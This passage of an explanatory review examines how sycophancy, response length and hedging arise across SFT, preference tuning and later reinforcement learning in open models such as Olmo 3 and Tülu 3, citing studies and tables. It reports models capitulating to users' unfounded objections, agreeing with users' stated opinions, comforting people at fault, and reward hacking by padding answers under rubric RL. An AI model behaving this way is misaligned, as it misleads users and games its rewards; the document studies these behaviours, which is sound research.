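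Their capitulation test uses 1,000 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The questions lean towards easy facts because the test includes only those that all 49 models in the study answered correctly. The 11 objections range from "Are you sure?" to "That's wrong! Acknowledge the mistake." The rates below are averages over all 11.

| Training after SFT | Capitulation |
|---|---|
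| None | 12.5% |
| DPO on all the Olmo 3 pairs | 31.6% |
| DPO on pairs judged by GPT-4.1 only | 21.1% |
| DPO on strong–weak pairs only (Qwen3 32B chosen, Qwen3 0.6B rejected) | 38.1% |
| DPO on the same strong–weak pairs with the labels reversed | 0.6% |
| More SFT, on the chosen answers only | 21.3% |

(The main text of the paper gives 35 per cent for the strong–weak pairs, and its detailed results give 38.1.)

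The full DPO stage added 19.1 points, and the judged pairs alone added 8.6, or 45 per cent of that. In log-odds, the judged pairs alone added 0.63, slightly more than half of the full stage's 1.17. The strong–weak pairs alone added 25.6 points, more than the full dataset did, so the two effects can't be treated as shares of the total. It is clearer that the larger rise came from pairs no judge had read.

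Reversing the labels is the most informative comparison in the table. With the same prompts and answers, capitulation fell from 38.1 to 0.6 per cent, so which answer is labelled as preferred matters far more than exposure to the text. Reversal isn't a remedy, however, since the model's accuracy on the whole of MMLU fell from 56.3 per cent after SFT to 39.3 per cent, partly because many of its answers contained no readable choice.

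Imitating the chosen answers also raised capitulation, but less than half as much as DPO did. Blank and colleagues tried six other methods that train on preferred and rejected answers, and all six produced higher capitulation rates than DPO. The effect therefore doesn't depend on the exact DPO formula.

The rise in capitulation from 12.5 to 31.6 per cent applies only to objections that offer no alternative answer. When the user names a wrong option ("That's wrong, the answer is B!"), the SFT model already capitulates in 97.5 per cent of cases and the DPO model in 96.7 per cent. Preference tuning added nothing on that test, which fits the claim that SFT already supplies most sycophancy.

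Tülu 3, an earlier open model family from the same institute, provides a second case. A GPT judge selected all of its preference pairs, and tuning on them slightly reduced capitulation in the 8-billion-parameter model, from 11.4 to 7.0 per cent. Blank and colleagues also tuned the same SFT model on the same preference prompts, but had Qwen3 32B write the chosen answers and Qwen3 0.6B the rejected ones. With those pairs, capitulation rose to 27.0 per cent.

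### How a habit can spread without a judge

DPO assumes that a judge with some reward $r$ prefers one answer to another with probability $\sigma$ of the difference in reward. Suppose instead that one model, $C$, writes every chosen answer and another, $R$, every rejected one. Given two answers to the same prompt, without labels, Bayes' rule gives the probability that $y_1$ is the chosen one:

$$P(y_1\text{ chosen})=\sigma\left(\log\frac{p_C(y_1)}{p_R(y_1)}-\log\frac{p_C(y_2)}{p_R(y_2)}\right)$$

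This has the same form as DPO's assumption, with $\log\frac{p_C(y)}{p_R(y)}$ in place of the reward. DPO therefore trains the student as though a judge had rewarded answers for resembling $C$'s rather than $R$'s. Any trait that distinguishes $C$'s answers from $R$'s can spread to the student this way, including traits that nobody would reward.

Blank and colleagues replaced the probabilities with each teacher's capitulation rate, $s_C$ and $s_R$, and used $\ln(s_C/s_R)$ to predict the student's rate. Qwen3 32B capitulates in 13.6 per cent of cases and Qwen3 0.6B in 0.6 per cent, so the log-ratio is about 3.1. They trained 15 students on answers from different pairs of teachers, always from the same model family. The log-ratio accounted for 76 per cent of the variation in the students' capitulation ($R^2=0.76$).

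The fit is close, but the teacher that capitulated more was usually also the more capable one. The gap between the two teachers' MMLU accuracy predicts the students' rates about equally well. With the original pair included, the published figures give an $R^2$ of about 0.80 for the accuracy gap and 0.77 for the log-ratio. Only pairs in which the weaker teacher capitulates more can separate the two explanations, and there are two sets of such pairs.

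| Chosen / rejected teacher | Teachers' capitulation | Teachers' accuracy | Student's capitulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B / 32B | 46.4% / 27.1% | 55.9% / 71.6% | 17.9% |
| OLMo 2 32B / 7B | 27.1% / 46.4% | 71.6% / 55.9% | 11.9% |
| Qwen3 4B / 14B | 6.7% / 5.3% | 67.2% / 76.2% | 6.6% |
| Qwen3 14B / 4B | 5.3% / 6.7% | 76.2% / 67.2% | 24.5% |

With the OLMo 2 teachers, the student capitulated more when the weaker but more capitulating model wrote the chosen answers, as Blank and colleagues would predict. With the Qwen3 teachers, it capitulated much more when the stronger but slightly less capitulating model wrote them. The Qwen3 teachers differ by only 1.4 points in capitulation, so they are a weak test of the log-ratio, but that small difference can't explain why the student's rate moved from 6.6 to 24.5 per cent. Learning from a more capable model may make a student more likely to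 capitulate. Four students are too few to settle this, particularly since the published error margins account for the sampling of questions but not for variation between training runs.

Neither explanation requires a judge that favours capitulation. The preference data contain hardly any capitulation. Only 4 per cent of the pairs involve conversations of more than one turn, and a search found just 11 in which the user corrects a fact. Blank and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 5 check for a general preference for agreement, of the kind that Shapira and colleagues analyse. In pairs where only one answer endorsed a false premise from the user, that answer was chosen just 10.6 per cent of the time. This figure covers the whole dataset, so it doesn't isolate GPT-4.1's choices, but it makes it unlikely that the model simply learned that agreement wins.

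The signal is also spread across many preference pairs. Removing the 60,000 pairs that a data-attribution method rated most suspicious did not reduce capitulation, while training on 75,000 randomly chosen strong–weak pairs was enough to raise it to 31.1 per cent. A developer is therefore unlikely to find the cause by reading examples.

### Why the judged pairs had less effect

In the strong–weak data, the same model always wins, so every pair pushes the student in the same direction. The judged pairs came from 23 models, and one model's answer could win on one prompt and lose on another. Its habits then appeared on both sides of the comparison and partly cancelled out. GPT-4.1 presumably still picked capable models more often than weak ones, and capable models tend to capitulate more. Blank and colleagues averaged the capitulation rates of the winning and losing models, weighting each model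 by how many answers it supplied, and found that the student trained on judged pairs fitted the same line as the others.

This weakens the common assumption, which *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) states, that a reward signal from an AI judge inherits that model's blind spots and linguistic biases. The assumption may well hold for length or confident wording, which a judge can see in every pair. In the case of capitulation, GPT-4.1 may have mainly selected teachers, by choosing good answers from models that happened to have the habit, even though the answers didn't show it. Replacing GPT-4.1 with an unbiased judge might then change very little, because that judge would choose many of the same answers.

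The two routes can also overlap. Fein and colleagues found that reward models slightly favour or penalise the writing style of particular language models, with correlations of about 0.1 on average and 0.2 to 0.4 for some models. A judge with this bias would select certain teachers for their style, and the student could then pick up those teachers' other habits.

The 8.6-point rise also doesn't isolate the judge's contribution, because the judged and strong–weak pairs differ in the source of both their answers and their labels. Measuring that contribution requires runs that keep the answers the same and change only the labels.

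### Three training runs to locate the source

The tester should start three DPO runs from the same SFT model with the same settings. The first uses the judge's pairs unchanged. The second uses the same pairs, but a coin toss determines which answer is labeled chosen. The third keeps the judge's labels but includes only pairs whose answers match on the habit. If the habit is length, the two answers have nearly the same number of tokens, and if it is flattery, both contain a compliment or neither does.

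The shuffled run works as a control because random labels give DPO nothing systematic to learn. Let $m$ be the bracket inside $\sigma$ in the DPO objective. When each answer is equally likely to be labelled as chosen, the average objective for a pair is

$$\tfrac12\log\sigma(m)+\tfrac12\log\sigma(-m)$$

which is highest at $m=0$, where the SFT model already is. A real run will still change somewhat as it fits the noise in a finite set of labels, and the shuffled run measures that change. It does not measure the effect of imitating the answers, because the pushes towards and away from each one cancel on average. For that, the tester can add a run of SFT on the chosen answers, as Blank and colleagues did.

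With invented rates for a habit that starts at 10 per cent, the results might look like this:

| Judged pairs | Shuffled labels | Matched pairs | Likely source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | 10% | 11% | The judge's choices between answers with and without the habit |
| 33% | 10% | 30% | The judge's choices, through some other difference between the answers |
| 33% | 31% | 32% | The training itself, whatever the labels |

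Only the pattern in the top row justifies saying that the judge installed the habit by rewarding it. We would expect the pattern in the middle row if the judge had selected capable teachers that happened to have the habit. Here too, the comparison should use log-odds, with the gap calculated separately for each kind of prompt.

Matching discards data, and a small matched set might leave the habit unchanged simply because it is small. In the strong–weak experiments, 10,000 pairs raised capitulation to only 14.3 per cent, compared with 27.3 per cent for 50,000 pairs. The tester should compare the matched set with a random sample of the judged pairs that has the same size and mix of prompts. The mix could otherwise differ, because short factual questions are more likely than essay requests to have two answers of equal length.

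Matching on one habit can also shift the training pressure to another. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that this happens when a reward model relies on several correlated features and a developer corrects only one. If confident answers also tend to be longer, a judge that can no longer choose by length may choose by confidence more consistently. Testers should therefore measure length, hedging, praise and capitulation in every run, not just the habit they set out to match.

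Capitulation has to be matched differently, because it hardly ever appears in the pairs. One option is to keep only pairs written by two models that capitulate at similar rates and are about equally accurate. A stricter test is to have one model write both answers to every prompt and let the judge choose between them. If capitulation then rises after training on the judge's labels but not on shuffled ones, the cause must be the judge's preferences between that model's answers.

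## Sycophancy in released models before and after later reinforcement learning

Running those three DPO experiments requires the preference data and enough computing power to repeat the tuning, but testing public checkpoints requires neither. The developers of Olmo 3 and Tülu 3 released each model as it stood before and after RL, so anyone can give both versions the same sycophancy test. The comparison shows how a habit changed during RL, though only for one training run per family. It can't show whether the habit carried over from preference tuning, because neither family includes a matched model that skipped that stage.

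### Scores on three tests

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested the public checkpoints of three open model families. Olmo 3 7B and Tülu 3 8B went through RL after preference tuning. SmolLM3 3B did not, and its developers finished it by merging two checkpoints.

The first test, SycEval, uses 500 maths and 500 medical questions. When a model answers one correctly, another model argues for a wrong answer, using anything from a plain contradiction to an invented journal article. The score is the share of cases in which the tested model switches to a wrong answer. In the stated-opinions test, a user gives a short biography that includes views on politics, philosophy or language research, then asks which of two positions the model supports. The score is the share of clear answers that agree with the user, and 50 per cent is neutral. ELEPHANT measures social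 sycophancy in open-ended answers. GPT-4o checks each answer for behaviours such as comforting the user, avoiding direct guidance and accepting the user's assumptions, and the score averages the rates of four such behaviours.

| Test | Model | After SFT | After preference tuning | After RL | Change during RL, in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval | Olmo 3 7B | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% | +0.18 |
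| SycEval | Tülu 3 8B | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% | +0.02 |
| Stated opinions | Olmo 3 7B | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% | +1.16 |
| Stated opinions | Tülu 3 8B | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% | +0.22 |
| ELEPHANT | Olmo 3 7B | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% | −0.10 |
| ELEPHANT | Tülu 3 8B | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% | +0.02 |

RL barely changed Tülu 3's scores, but in Olmo 3 the share of answers that opposed the user's opinion fell from 18.2 to 6.5 per cent. Agreement rose on all three topics, most of all on politics, where it went from 75.2 to 93.0 per cent. Across three sampling seeds, the standard deviations for the two Olmo 3 checkpoints were at most 0.7 points, so sampling noise can't explain the rise.

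Olmo 3's 4.1-point rise on SycEval is harder to interpret. It came entirely from the maths questions, where the rate rose from 53.5 to 60.6 per cent, while the medical rate fell slightly, from 82.2 to 81.6. The published margins of error are about 2 points on each overall score, but they may be too narrow because each question has several rebuttals, whose outcomes are probably related. SmolLM3's score fell by 5.4 points when its developers merged two checkpoints, so a shift of this size can happen without any RL. SycEval also presents each argument both as a reply to the model's answer and as a note before the question, so the overall score combines capitulation after answering with deference to an argument given beforehand.

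Some ELEPHANT sub-scores changed more than the averages did. One part of the test uses 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The forum judged the writer to be at fault in every one of these posts. Preference tuning moved five sycophancy sub-scores by more than 10 points, and four of them come from these posts.

| Behaviour | After SFT | After preference tuning | After RL |
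|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 comforts the writer at fault | 74.0% | 87.6% | 82.4% |
| Olmo 3 avoids direct guidance | 65.8% | 83.9% | 87.0% |
| Olmo 3 accepts the writer's framing | 87.7% | 70.5% | 74.3% |
| Tülu 3 avoids direct guidance | 67.2% | 82.8% | 83.2% |
| Tülu 3 sides with the user on philosophy | 77.2% | 90.4% | 92.2% |

In every row, the score after RL is closer to the score after preference tuning than to the score after SFT. RL removed 5.2 of the 13.6 points that preference tuning had added to Olmo 3's score for comforting, the behaviour here closest to flattery. It also reversed a small part of the drop in accepted framing and slightly strengthened the other three changes. Large effects of preference tuning thus mostly remained after RL, whether tuning had raised or lowered the behaviour.

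### What the RL stages rewarded

Yang and colleagues call the last training stage of both families RLVR (reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards), but an AI judge scored Olmo 3's responses to general chat prompts. Those prompts are the part of the training most like a conversation about a user's opinions, so Olmo 3's rise on the stated-opinions test isn't evidence of how training with a verifier alone affects deference.

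The judge may have preferred answers that agreed with the user. Olmo 3's verifiers also rewarded the model for following formatting instructions, so it may have learned to treat everything in the user's message, including an opinion, as something to go along with. Telling these explanations apart would take another RL run from the same DPO checkpoint without the judged prompts.

*Where and What to Reward?* (2026) gives some reason to suspect the judged prompts. It trained Llama 3.2 3B Instruct with different combinations of reward and prompts, then measured chat quality. The starting model scored 20.8 on AlpacaEval 2 and 26.0 on Arena-Hard. With a verifier, the scores stayed close, at 23.0 to 23.3 and 25.0 to 27.2 respectively. With a reward model, they rose to 29.9 and 31.4 when training used maths prompts, and to 35.1 and 45.9 when it used chat prompts. A reward for overall quality thus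 changed open-ended answers much more than a verifier did, even when training used only maths prompts. However, the benchmarks don't measure sycophancy, and the reward model was not the judge that trained Olmo 3.

The small changes for Tülu 3 would make sense if its RL rewarded only answers that a program could check. OLMo 2, an earlier family from the same institute, had a stage of this kind. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports that a model solving a maths problem in that stage earned a reward only for a correct answer. But Olmo 3 shows that the RLVR label alone is not enough to establish that Tülu 3 was trained this way. A tester who wants a verifier-only comparison would first need to confirm the reward functions in the training recipe.

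### Whether SFT had already supplied the behaviour

Yang and colleagues argue that preference tuning is blamed too much for sycophancy. They compared SFT and preference-tuned checkpoints from three model families on three tests, and in all nine cases the SFT checkpoint's sycophancy score was at least 92 per cent of the preference-tuned one's. Preference tuning raised the score in only four cases, by 4.2 points on average. If most of the sycophancy was there before preference tuning, its persistence through later RL is weak evidence that habits learned from a judge persist.

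The share of sycophancy attributed to SFT depends on the baseline. A neutral model scores 50 on the stated-opinions test, so Olmo 3 is 29.6 points above neutral after SFT (79.6) and 43.5 points above in its final version (93.5). The SFT excess is therefore 68 per cent of the final excess, compared with 85 per cent when raw scores are used. For Tülu 3, the SFT excess is 83 per cent of the excess after preference tuning, compared with 92 per cent for raw scores. SFT still accounts for most of the sycophancy on this test, but the raw ratios understate the contribution of the later stages.

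The argument fails for Olmo 3 when the user objects without offering another answer. On that test, Blank and colleagues found that the model capitulated only 40 per cent as often after SFT as after preference tuning, and that the rate then stayed about the same after RL. SycEval's objections always name a wrong answer, and the SFT model already gave in to objections of that kind almost every time. The two studies therefore agree more than their conclusions suggest. SFT had made Olmo 3 likely to accept a user's alternative answer, and preference tuning made it more likely to give up its own answer when the user objected without offering one. For Tülu 3, both studies found slightly less capitulation after preference tuning.

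Yang and colleagues also looked for the source of the sycophancy in the training data. They gave the model prompts containing a user's biography and opinion, and compared its internal activations when it chose the answer that agreed with the user and when it chose the other answer. The average difference gives a direction associated with agreement, and they measured how strongly each training example activated it. SFT and preference examples scored about the same on average, though preference data scored somewhat higher in Olmo 3. Since SFT used about 17 times as many examples as preference tuning in Olmo 3 and 7 times as many in Tülu 3, they concluded that SFT exposed the models to far more sycophancy. The four highest-scoring datasets in each family were also SFT datasets.

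This evidence is weaker than the test scores. A typical example from Olmo 3's highest-scoring dataset is a maths problem about a farmer who weighs his cattle, and the answer contains no flattery. Yang and colleagues note that datasets built around personas score highly. The direction may partly track the presence of named people, because every prompt used to find it contained a biography. When the researchers added the direction to Olmo 3's activations to make the model more sycophantic, its sycophancy score rose by only 0.8 on a 100-point scale, well within the error.

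Counting examples also ignores which answer in each preference pair was labeled as preferred. Blank and colleagues found, by reversing the labels, that this mattered more than the text itself. In all three families, the chosen answers activated the direction more than the rejected ones did. The method also can't assess the RL stages, because the developers released the prompts and rewards but not the answers the models wrote during training.

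### Deference and capitulation have different origins

How often a model changes its answer after a user's claim depends on both how strongly the claim moves the model and how firmly the model held its answer. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) measured these two factors separately at 13 checkpoints from five lineages, including Tülu 3 and OLMo 2 but not Olmo 3. They recorded the probability of each option in multiple-choice questions with and without a sentence such as "I think the answer is B".

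Let $\hat a$ be the model's answer without the sentence, and $x$ the option that the sentence names. The gap is the model's original lead for its own answer, and the push is how much of that lead the sentence removes:

$$\text{gap}_0=\log\frac{p_0(\hat a)}{p_0(x)},\qquad \text{push}=\text{gap}_0-\log\frac{p_s(\hat a)}{p_s(x)}$$

Here $p_0$ is the probability without the sentence and $p_s$ the probability with it. A flip occurs when $x$ becomes the model's top answer, which requires the push to be at least as large as the gap.

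Suppose a base model gives the correct answer a probability of 60 per cent and the wrong answer named by the user 20 per cent. The gap between their log probabilities is $\log 3\approx1.1$, so the wrong answer becomes more likely if the user's sentence shifts the gap by 1.5 in its favour. After post-training, the probabilities are 95 and 1 per cent and the gap is about 4.6, so even a shift of 3 doesn't change the answer. The post-trained model looks more resistant, although the user's sentence shifted it twice as far.

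The real models followed a similar pattern. Post-training multiplied the top answer's median lead over the second-best by 2 to 20, while accuracy usually changed by only a few points. In Tülu 3, the lead was about the same before and after RL, so a change in firmness is unlikely to be masking a change in deference on these questions. Yang and colleagues didn't measure firmness for Olmo 3's opinions, so after RL that model may have given more weight to the user's view or held its own less firmly. Asking the same questions without the biography would help distinguish these explanations.

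Yao and colleagues conclude that deference begins in pretraining. They compared ten pairs of sentences that differed in source or wording, such as a professor's statement and one from a stranger who is nearly always wrong. Across lineages and datasets, the base model and its released version ranked the two sentences the same way in 196 of 200 cases. Some of this effect has little to do with trust in a source. "One of the listed options is B" gives no information about which answer is correct, yet it had at least half the effect of a professor's statement. In base models, the professor's statement added only about one unit of log-odds to that. Base models therefore respond to suggested answers, but post-training in several families greatly increased the weight they gave to users and experts.

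Capitulation, in which a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects, arises later in training. When the user replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right," base models mostly kept their correct answers. Released models abandoned more than half of the correct answers they had given with low confidence, and between 6 and 52 per cent of those they had given with the highest confidence. The behaviour was already present after SFT. In Tülu 3, the SFT checkpoint capitulated most and DPO reduced the rate, as in the other two studies. In OLMo 2, the rate rose at each stage from SFT to DPO to the final model.

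OLMo 2's capitulation increased across an RL stage whose reward came from checking answers. So when interpreting Olmo 3, an increase in sycophancy after RL isn't enough to show that a judge rewarded it during that stage. One run can't show why OLMo 2's capitulation increased, and the rise may have been an accidental side effect. A habit from preference tuning could also have grown during RL without a judge, since GPT-4o had earlier rated OLMo 2's synthetic preference data for helpfulness, truthfulness, honesty and instruction-following.

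The choice of objection limits what a test can detect. When the user's reply named a wrong answer, released models adopted it in 61 to 100 per cent of cases. OLMo 2 did so on all of its most firmly held answers at every stage after pretraining. With the score already at 100 per cent, even a much stronger push could not raise it.

### Which questions a model yields on

Two models can capitulate at the same rate but on different questions. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (Huang and Cai, 2026) tracks which questions models capitulate on across 741 checkpoints from 30 lineages, including 504 pretraining checkpoints. The main test uses 240 short moral stories, such as one in which the narrator puts peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly nut allergy. Huang and Cai insert a verdict of "wrong" or "acceptable" as though the model had already given it. The user then disagrees,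 challenges the answer or makes a neutral remark, and the model gives its verdict again.

Inserting the first answer lets Huang and Cai compare every checkpoint from the same position. Because the answer is inserted, abandoning it is sometimes right, so the test measures yielding and not necessarily error. For each story, they calculate how much the user's pressure changes the log-odds of abandoning the answer, compared with the neutral remark. The list of these values is the model's item map.

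They then ask how well an earlier checkpoint's map predicts the final model's map. Some verdicts change even without pressure, so they first make a prediction from the earlier checkpoint's answers when the user applies none, and then add its item map:

$$I=1-\frac{\text{squared error with the item map}}{\text{squared error without it}}$$

The errors are calculated on stories that were not used to fit the prediction. A value of 1 means the earlier map removes all the remaining error, and 0 means it doesn't help.

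For Tülu 3 8B, the model's own DPO checkpoint removed 85 per cent of the remaining error, while a sibling (a model other developers trained from the same base) removed 19 per cent. When Huang and Cai predicted the effects of 13 different user sentences separately, the figures were 78 and 7 per cent. On that broader measure, Olmo 3 7B Instruct's SFT checkpoint removed 53 per cent of the error and its DPO checkpoint removed 92 per cent. Siblings can differ widely, as two other models from the Llama 3.1 base show. When the user disagreed about the peanut story, Hermes 3's chance of dropping the verdict rose from 12 to 94 per cent, while that of Meta's Instruct model rose from 49 to 60 per cent.

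This result could mean that preference tuning leaves durable habits, or only that later RL was too mild to disturb the pattern. Huang and Cai's models trained by RL directly from the base, with no SFT or preference tuning, support the second explanation. The base model's map still removed 94 per cent of the error for the model trained on maths and 91 per cent for the one trained on code, so RL can evidently leave a map almost intact when no judge has shaped it. The figure was only 33 per cent for the model trained to follow instructions, so the kind of reward also matters. These figures were measured with plain "User" and "Assistant" labels, and they fell to between 5 and 76 per cent with the models' own chat format.

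The same finding makes the instruction-following verifier, as well as the judge, a plausible cause of the rise in Olmo 3's agreement with users. It also suggests that RL can be called "mild" only with respect to a particular behaviour. Olmo 3's RL changed its stated opinions a great deal, even though its DPO checkpoint still predicts most of the item map. In OLMo 2 32B, by contrast, most of the final map formed during RL, so a pattern that survives one RL stage may not survive another.

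The measure also misses some changes that matter to users. Huang and Cai fit a new level and scale each time they predict one map from another. If RL added the same amount to the log-odds of yielding on every story, the DPO map would still predict the final one perfectly, even though the model now yielded more often. A high $I$ therefore means the relative pattern across questions persisted, so the rate of yielding has to be reported separately.

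Sibling models can't serve as controls for preference tuning because they differ from the tuned model in SFT data, preference data and later RL, any of which could have changed which questions they yield on. Huang and Cai say that their comparisons locate changes but don't isolate a cause. Their margins of error reflect variation between stories, not between repeated training runs.

A tester with little time could use the item map from Tülu 3 70B's DPO checkpoint to find questions on which the released model is likely to yield. Huang and Cai found that 90 per cent of the stories in the checkpoint's most pressure-sensitive fifth were also in the final model's most sensitive fifth. The best overlap with a sibling was 50 per cent, and random selection would give 20. The same questions would be a poor test of whether yielding declined during RL. Some would have been selected because of chance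 variation in the DPO checkpoint's answers, so the group's average sensitivity would tend to fall on any new test.

### The control that the checkpoints lack

Tülu 3's agreement with stated opinions rose from 84.8 to 92.0 per cent during preference tuning, an increase of 0.72 in log-odds, and reached 93.5 per cent after RL. These scores don't show whether the effect of preference tuning persisted through RL. Testing this would require a control in which the same RL was applied directly to the SFT checkpoint. Carryover would be the difference in final log-odds between the released model and this control. If the control finished at 87 per cent, carryover would be 0.77. If it also reached 93.5 per cent, carryover would be zero, because RL alone would have produced the same agreement.

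Agreement with stated opinions would be a poor test even with a control, because preference tuning raised it by only 0.14 in log-odds in Olmo 3. If later RL kept that gap exactly, the control would finish at 92.6 per cent and the tuned model at 93.5. Two runs of the same RL could easily differ by 0.9 points. Bare objections, where Olmo 3's gap before RL was 1.17, or the Reddit posts would be much more likely to distinguish the outcomes.

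While developing Olmo 3 Think, Ettinger and colleagues ran RL from the DPO checkpoint and also directly from the SFT checkpoint, and found that performance improved more from the DPO checkpoint. Giving both resulting models the same sycophancy tests would provide the missing control for the Think line.

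## Length and hedging under later reinforcement learning

When a model is trained on sums checked by a verifier, there is no user to agree with or objection to give in to. But every answer has a length and almost any answer can include a caveat, so later rewards affect length and hedging directly. They can change both a great deal, regardless of what the model learned from the preference judge.

### Two forces on length under a verifier

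A verifier that compares a result with a known answer doesn't score length, yet response length often changes during training. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) separates two causes. One is the reward, which favours longer or shorter attempts at a problem depending on which are more often correct. The other is the loss, the formula that turns rewards into updates, which can weight long and short answers differently.

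In its usual form, GRPO averages over the tokens of each answer, which in effect divides the answer's advantage $A_i$ by its length:

$$\text{push on answer } y_i\;\propto\;\frac{A_i}{|y_i|}$$

In the earlier example of 17 × 24, the three correct answers had advantages of +1.29 and the five wrong ones had −0.77. Each token gets a push of 0.0129 in a correct answer of 100 tokens, but only 0.0032 in one of 400 tokens. For wrong answers, the pushes are −0.0077 and −0.0019. Training favors short answers among the correct ones and long answers among the wrong ones. If short and long answers are equally likely to be correct, the two effects cancel, because 0.375 × 1.29 is about equal to 0.625 × 0.77. Liu and colleagues also consider this bias minor in GRPO.

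The balance fails under Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO), a variant that limits updates for whole answers instead of single tokens. GSPO drops an answer from the update if its probability has already moved too far, and in practice it drops more wrong answers than correct ones. The remaining updates mostly push the model towards correct answers, most strongly towards short ones. When Liu and colleagues trained the same image-and-text model on the same data with both algorithms, its responses got longer under GRPO and much shorter under GSPO. Adding a set of harder maths problems to the data made responses get longer under GSPO too. Knowing that a run used a verifier is therefore not enough to predict whether responses will get longer or shorter.

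Liu and colleagues then multiplied each answer's loss in GSPO by its length, which cancels the division. Responses from two text-only models grew faster with this correction, called LUSPO. The first model finished with an average of 3,940 tokens, compared with 2,611 under GSPO, and the second with 11,014, compared with 6,757. Accuracy also improved, from 37.3 to 41.3 per cent across four maths benchmarks for the first model and from 68.0 to 80.0 per cent across two for the second. At least some of the added text was probably useful rather than verbose.

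### Shorter reasoning and lost reasoning

Training with a verifier can also shorten responses without a length penalty. In *Shorter but not Worse*, Bounhar, Abdine and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a model that reasons at length before answering, with a limit of about 16,000 tokens per response. Developers often discard easy problems because a group in which every answer is correct gives GRPO no training signal. Bounhar and colleagues kept the moderately easy ones and gave them extra weight. Solutions became nearly half as long, while accuracy on AIME25, a set of competition problems, rose from about 33 to 70 per cent during the first training stage.

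Much of that gain may have come from finishing within the token limit. At the start of training, more than 15 per cent of responses reached it, and a response cut off before its final answer earns no reward. Bounhar and colleagues argue that training mainly on hard problems teaches a model to associate reward with length. But GRPO compares answers only with others to the same problem, so a long answer gains no credit merely because hard problems need more steps. A more likely explanation is that short attempts at the easier problems succeeded while rambling ones ran out of tokens.

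Responses can shorten until they contain no written reasoning. In *Limits of Generalization in RLVR*, Alam and Rastogi (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to find the length of the longest increasing subsequence in a list of numbers. In the list 797, 476, 335, 452, 606, that subsequence is 335, 452, 606, so the answer is 3. When only this final number earned a reward, the model stopped writing out its reasoning within a few updates and gave terse answers.

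A small bonus for including a reasoning section kept responses close to their original length but didn't make the model rely on that reasoning. Nearly all responses now contained Python code, up from 35.1 per cent before training, but the model didn't work through the code to reach its answer. Final accuracy was similar with and without the bonus. In both cases, simple features of the number list predicted the model's answers well ($R^2$ of 0.87 with the bonus and 0.74 without), whereas they predicted nothing before training.

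All these measurements count the whole response, including the reasoning, but users who complain of verbosity usually mean the final answer, and the two lengths can move in opposite directions. Suppose a model writes 3,000 tokens of reasoning and a 300-token answer before RL, then 2,000 and 450 afterwards. Total length has fallen by 26 per cent, while the part the user reads has grown by half. A verifier that checks only the result does not score the explanation, so the final answer could remain long-winded even if RL halves the reasoning.

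### Length under a rubric

A rubric rewards what the final answer contains, so it encourages longer answers more directly. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on 12,519 medical questions, each with its own rubric. GPT-OSS-120B, a comparatively accurate judge, decided which criteria each answer met. The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters, despite a small KL penalty. The Qwen model has no separate reasoning stage, so the added text was in the answer a user would read.

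Three frontier models then compared the trained model's answers with the original's. When they used the rubric, they preferred the trained model on 85.8 per cent of questions. When the same three judged overall quality without it, they preferred the original on 78.4 per cent. (The paper's detailed counts, which leave out ties, give 86.3 and 82.2 per cent.) Their ratings without the rubric show what the extra length cost:

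| Quality, rated from 1 to 7 | Original model | After rubric RL |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The 78.4 per cent may overstate how often other readers would prefer the original, because the judges without a rubric were instructed to rate conciseness and to rank a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate answer. The effect was weaker on HealthBench, a separate set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. There the answers grew from 2,067 to 3,444 characters, and the judges without a rubric preferred the original on 57 per cent of questions, excluding ties.

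Mahmoud and colleagues trace the problem to what the rubrics reward. Presence-based criteria give credit when an answer includes something, such as a particular fact, and absence-based criteria give credit when it avoids something, such as a false statement. In a sample of 12,956 criteria, the presence-based ones carried 90.2 per cent of the weight and the absence-based ones 8.6 per cent. During training, the share of presence-based points that the model earned rose from 27.6 to 42.5 per cent, while its share of absence-based points fell from 51.6 to 49.6 per cent.

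Such a rubric can reward padding. Suppose each extra sentence has a 30 per cent chance of earning a presence-based point and a 20 per cent chance of containing an error, and an answer with no errors earns one more point. On average, the first extra sentence gains 0.3 points and loses at most 0.2, so adding it raises the expected score. Once the answer contains an error, that point is lost and further errors don't lower the score.

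The published evidence for this mechanism is correlational. Across checkpoints of one run, longer answers to the same question earned more presence-based points (correlation 0.53), while absence-based points showed no such relationship. But both length and presence-based points rose over the run, so some correlation would appear even if neither caused the other. Repeating the training with a different balance of criteria would be a stronger test.

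Answers also grew more under a weaker judge. Medical answers reached 4.1 times their original length with GPT-4o-mini applying the rubric, compared with 2.8 times with GPT-OSS-120B. GPT-4o-mini often credited answers that met only part of a criterion or merely touched on its topic. By the end of training, all three frontier judges rejected 65 per cent of the credit it had newly given, up from 39 per cent at the start. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figure stayed between 15 and 21 per cent. A lenient judge rewards loosely relevant sentences more, which probably contributed to the extra growth, although each setting had only one training run.

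A judge's general accuracy doesn't reliably predict such effects, because accuracy on a fixed set of answers doesn't show which errors a model will learn to exploit. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models on rubrics with a range of judges. An 8-billion-parameter model scored 0.46 on HealthBench after training with Grok 4.20 as the judge and 0.37 with GPT-OSS 20B, even though GPT-OSS 20B agreed more closely with the reference judges.

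### Disclaimers that earn rubric points

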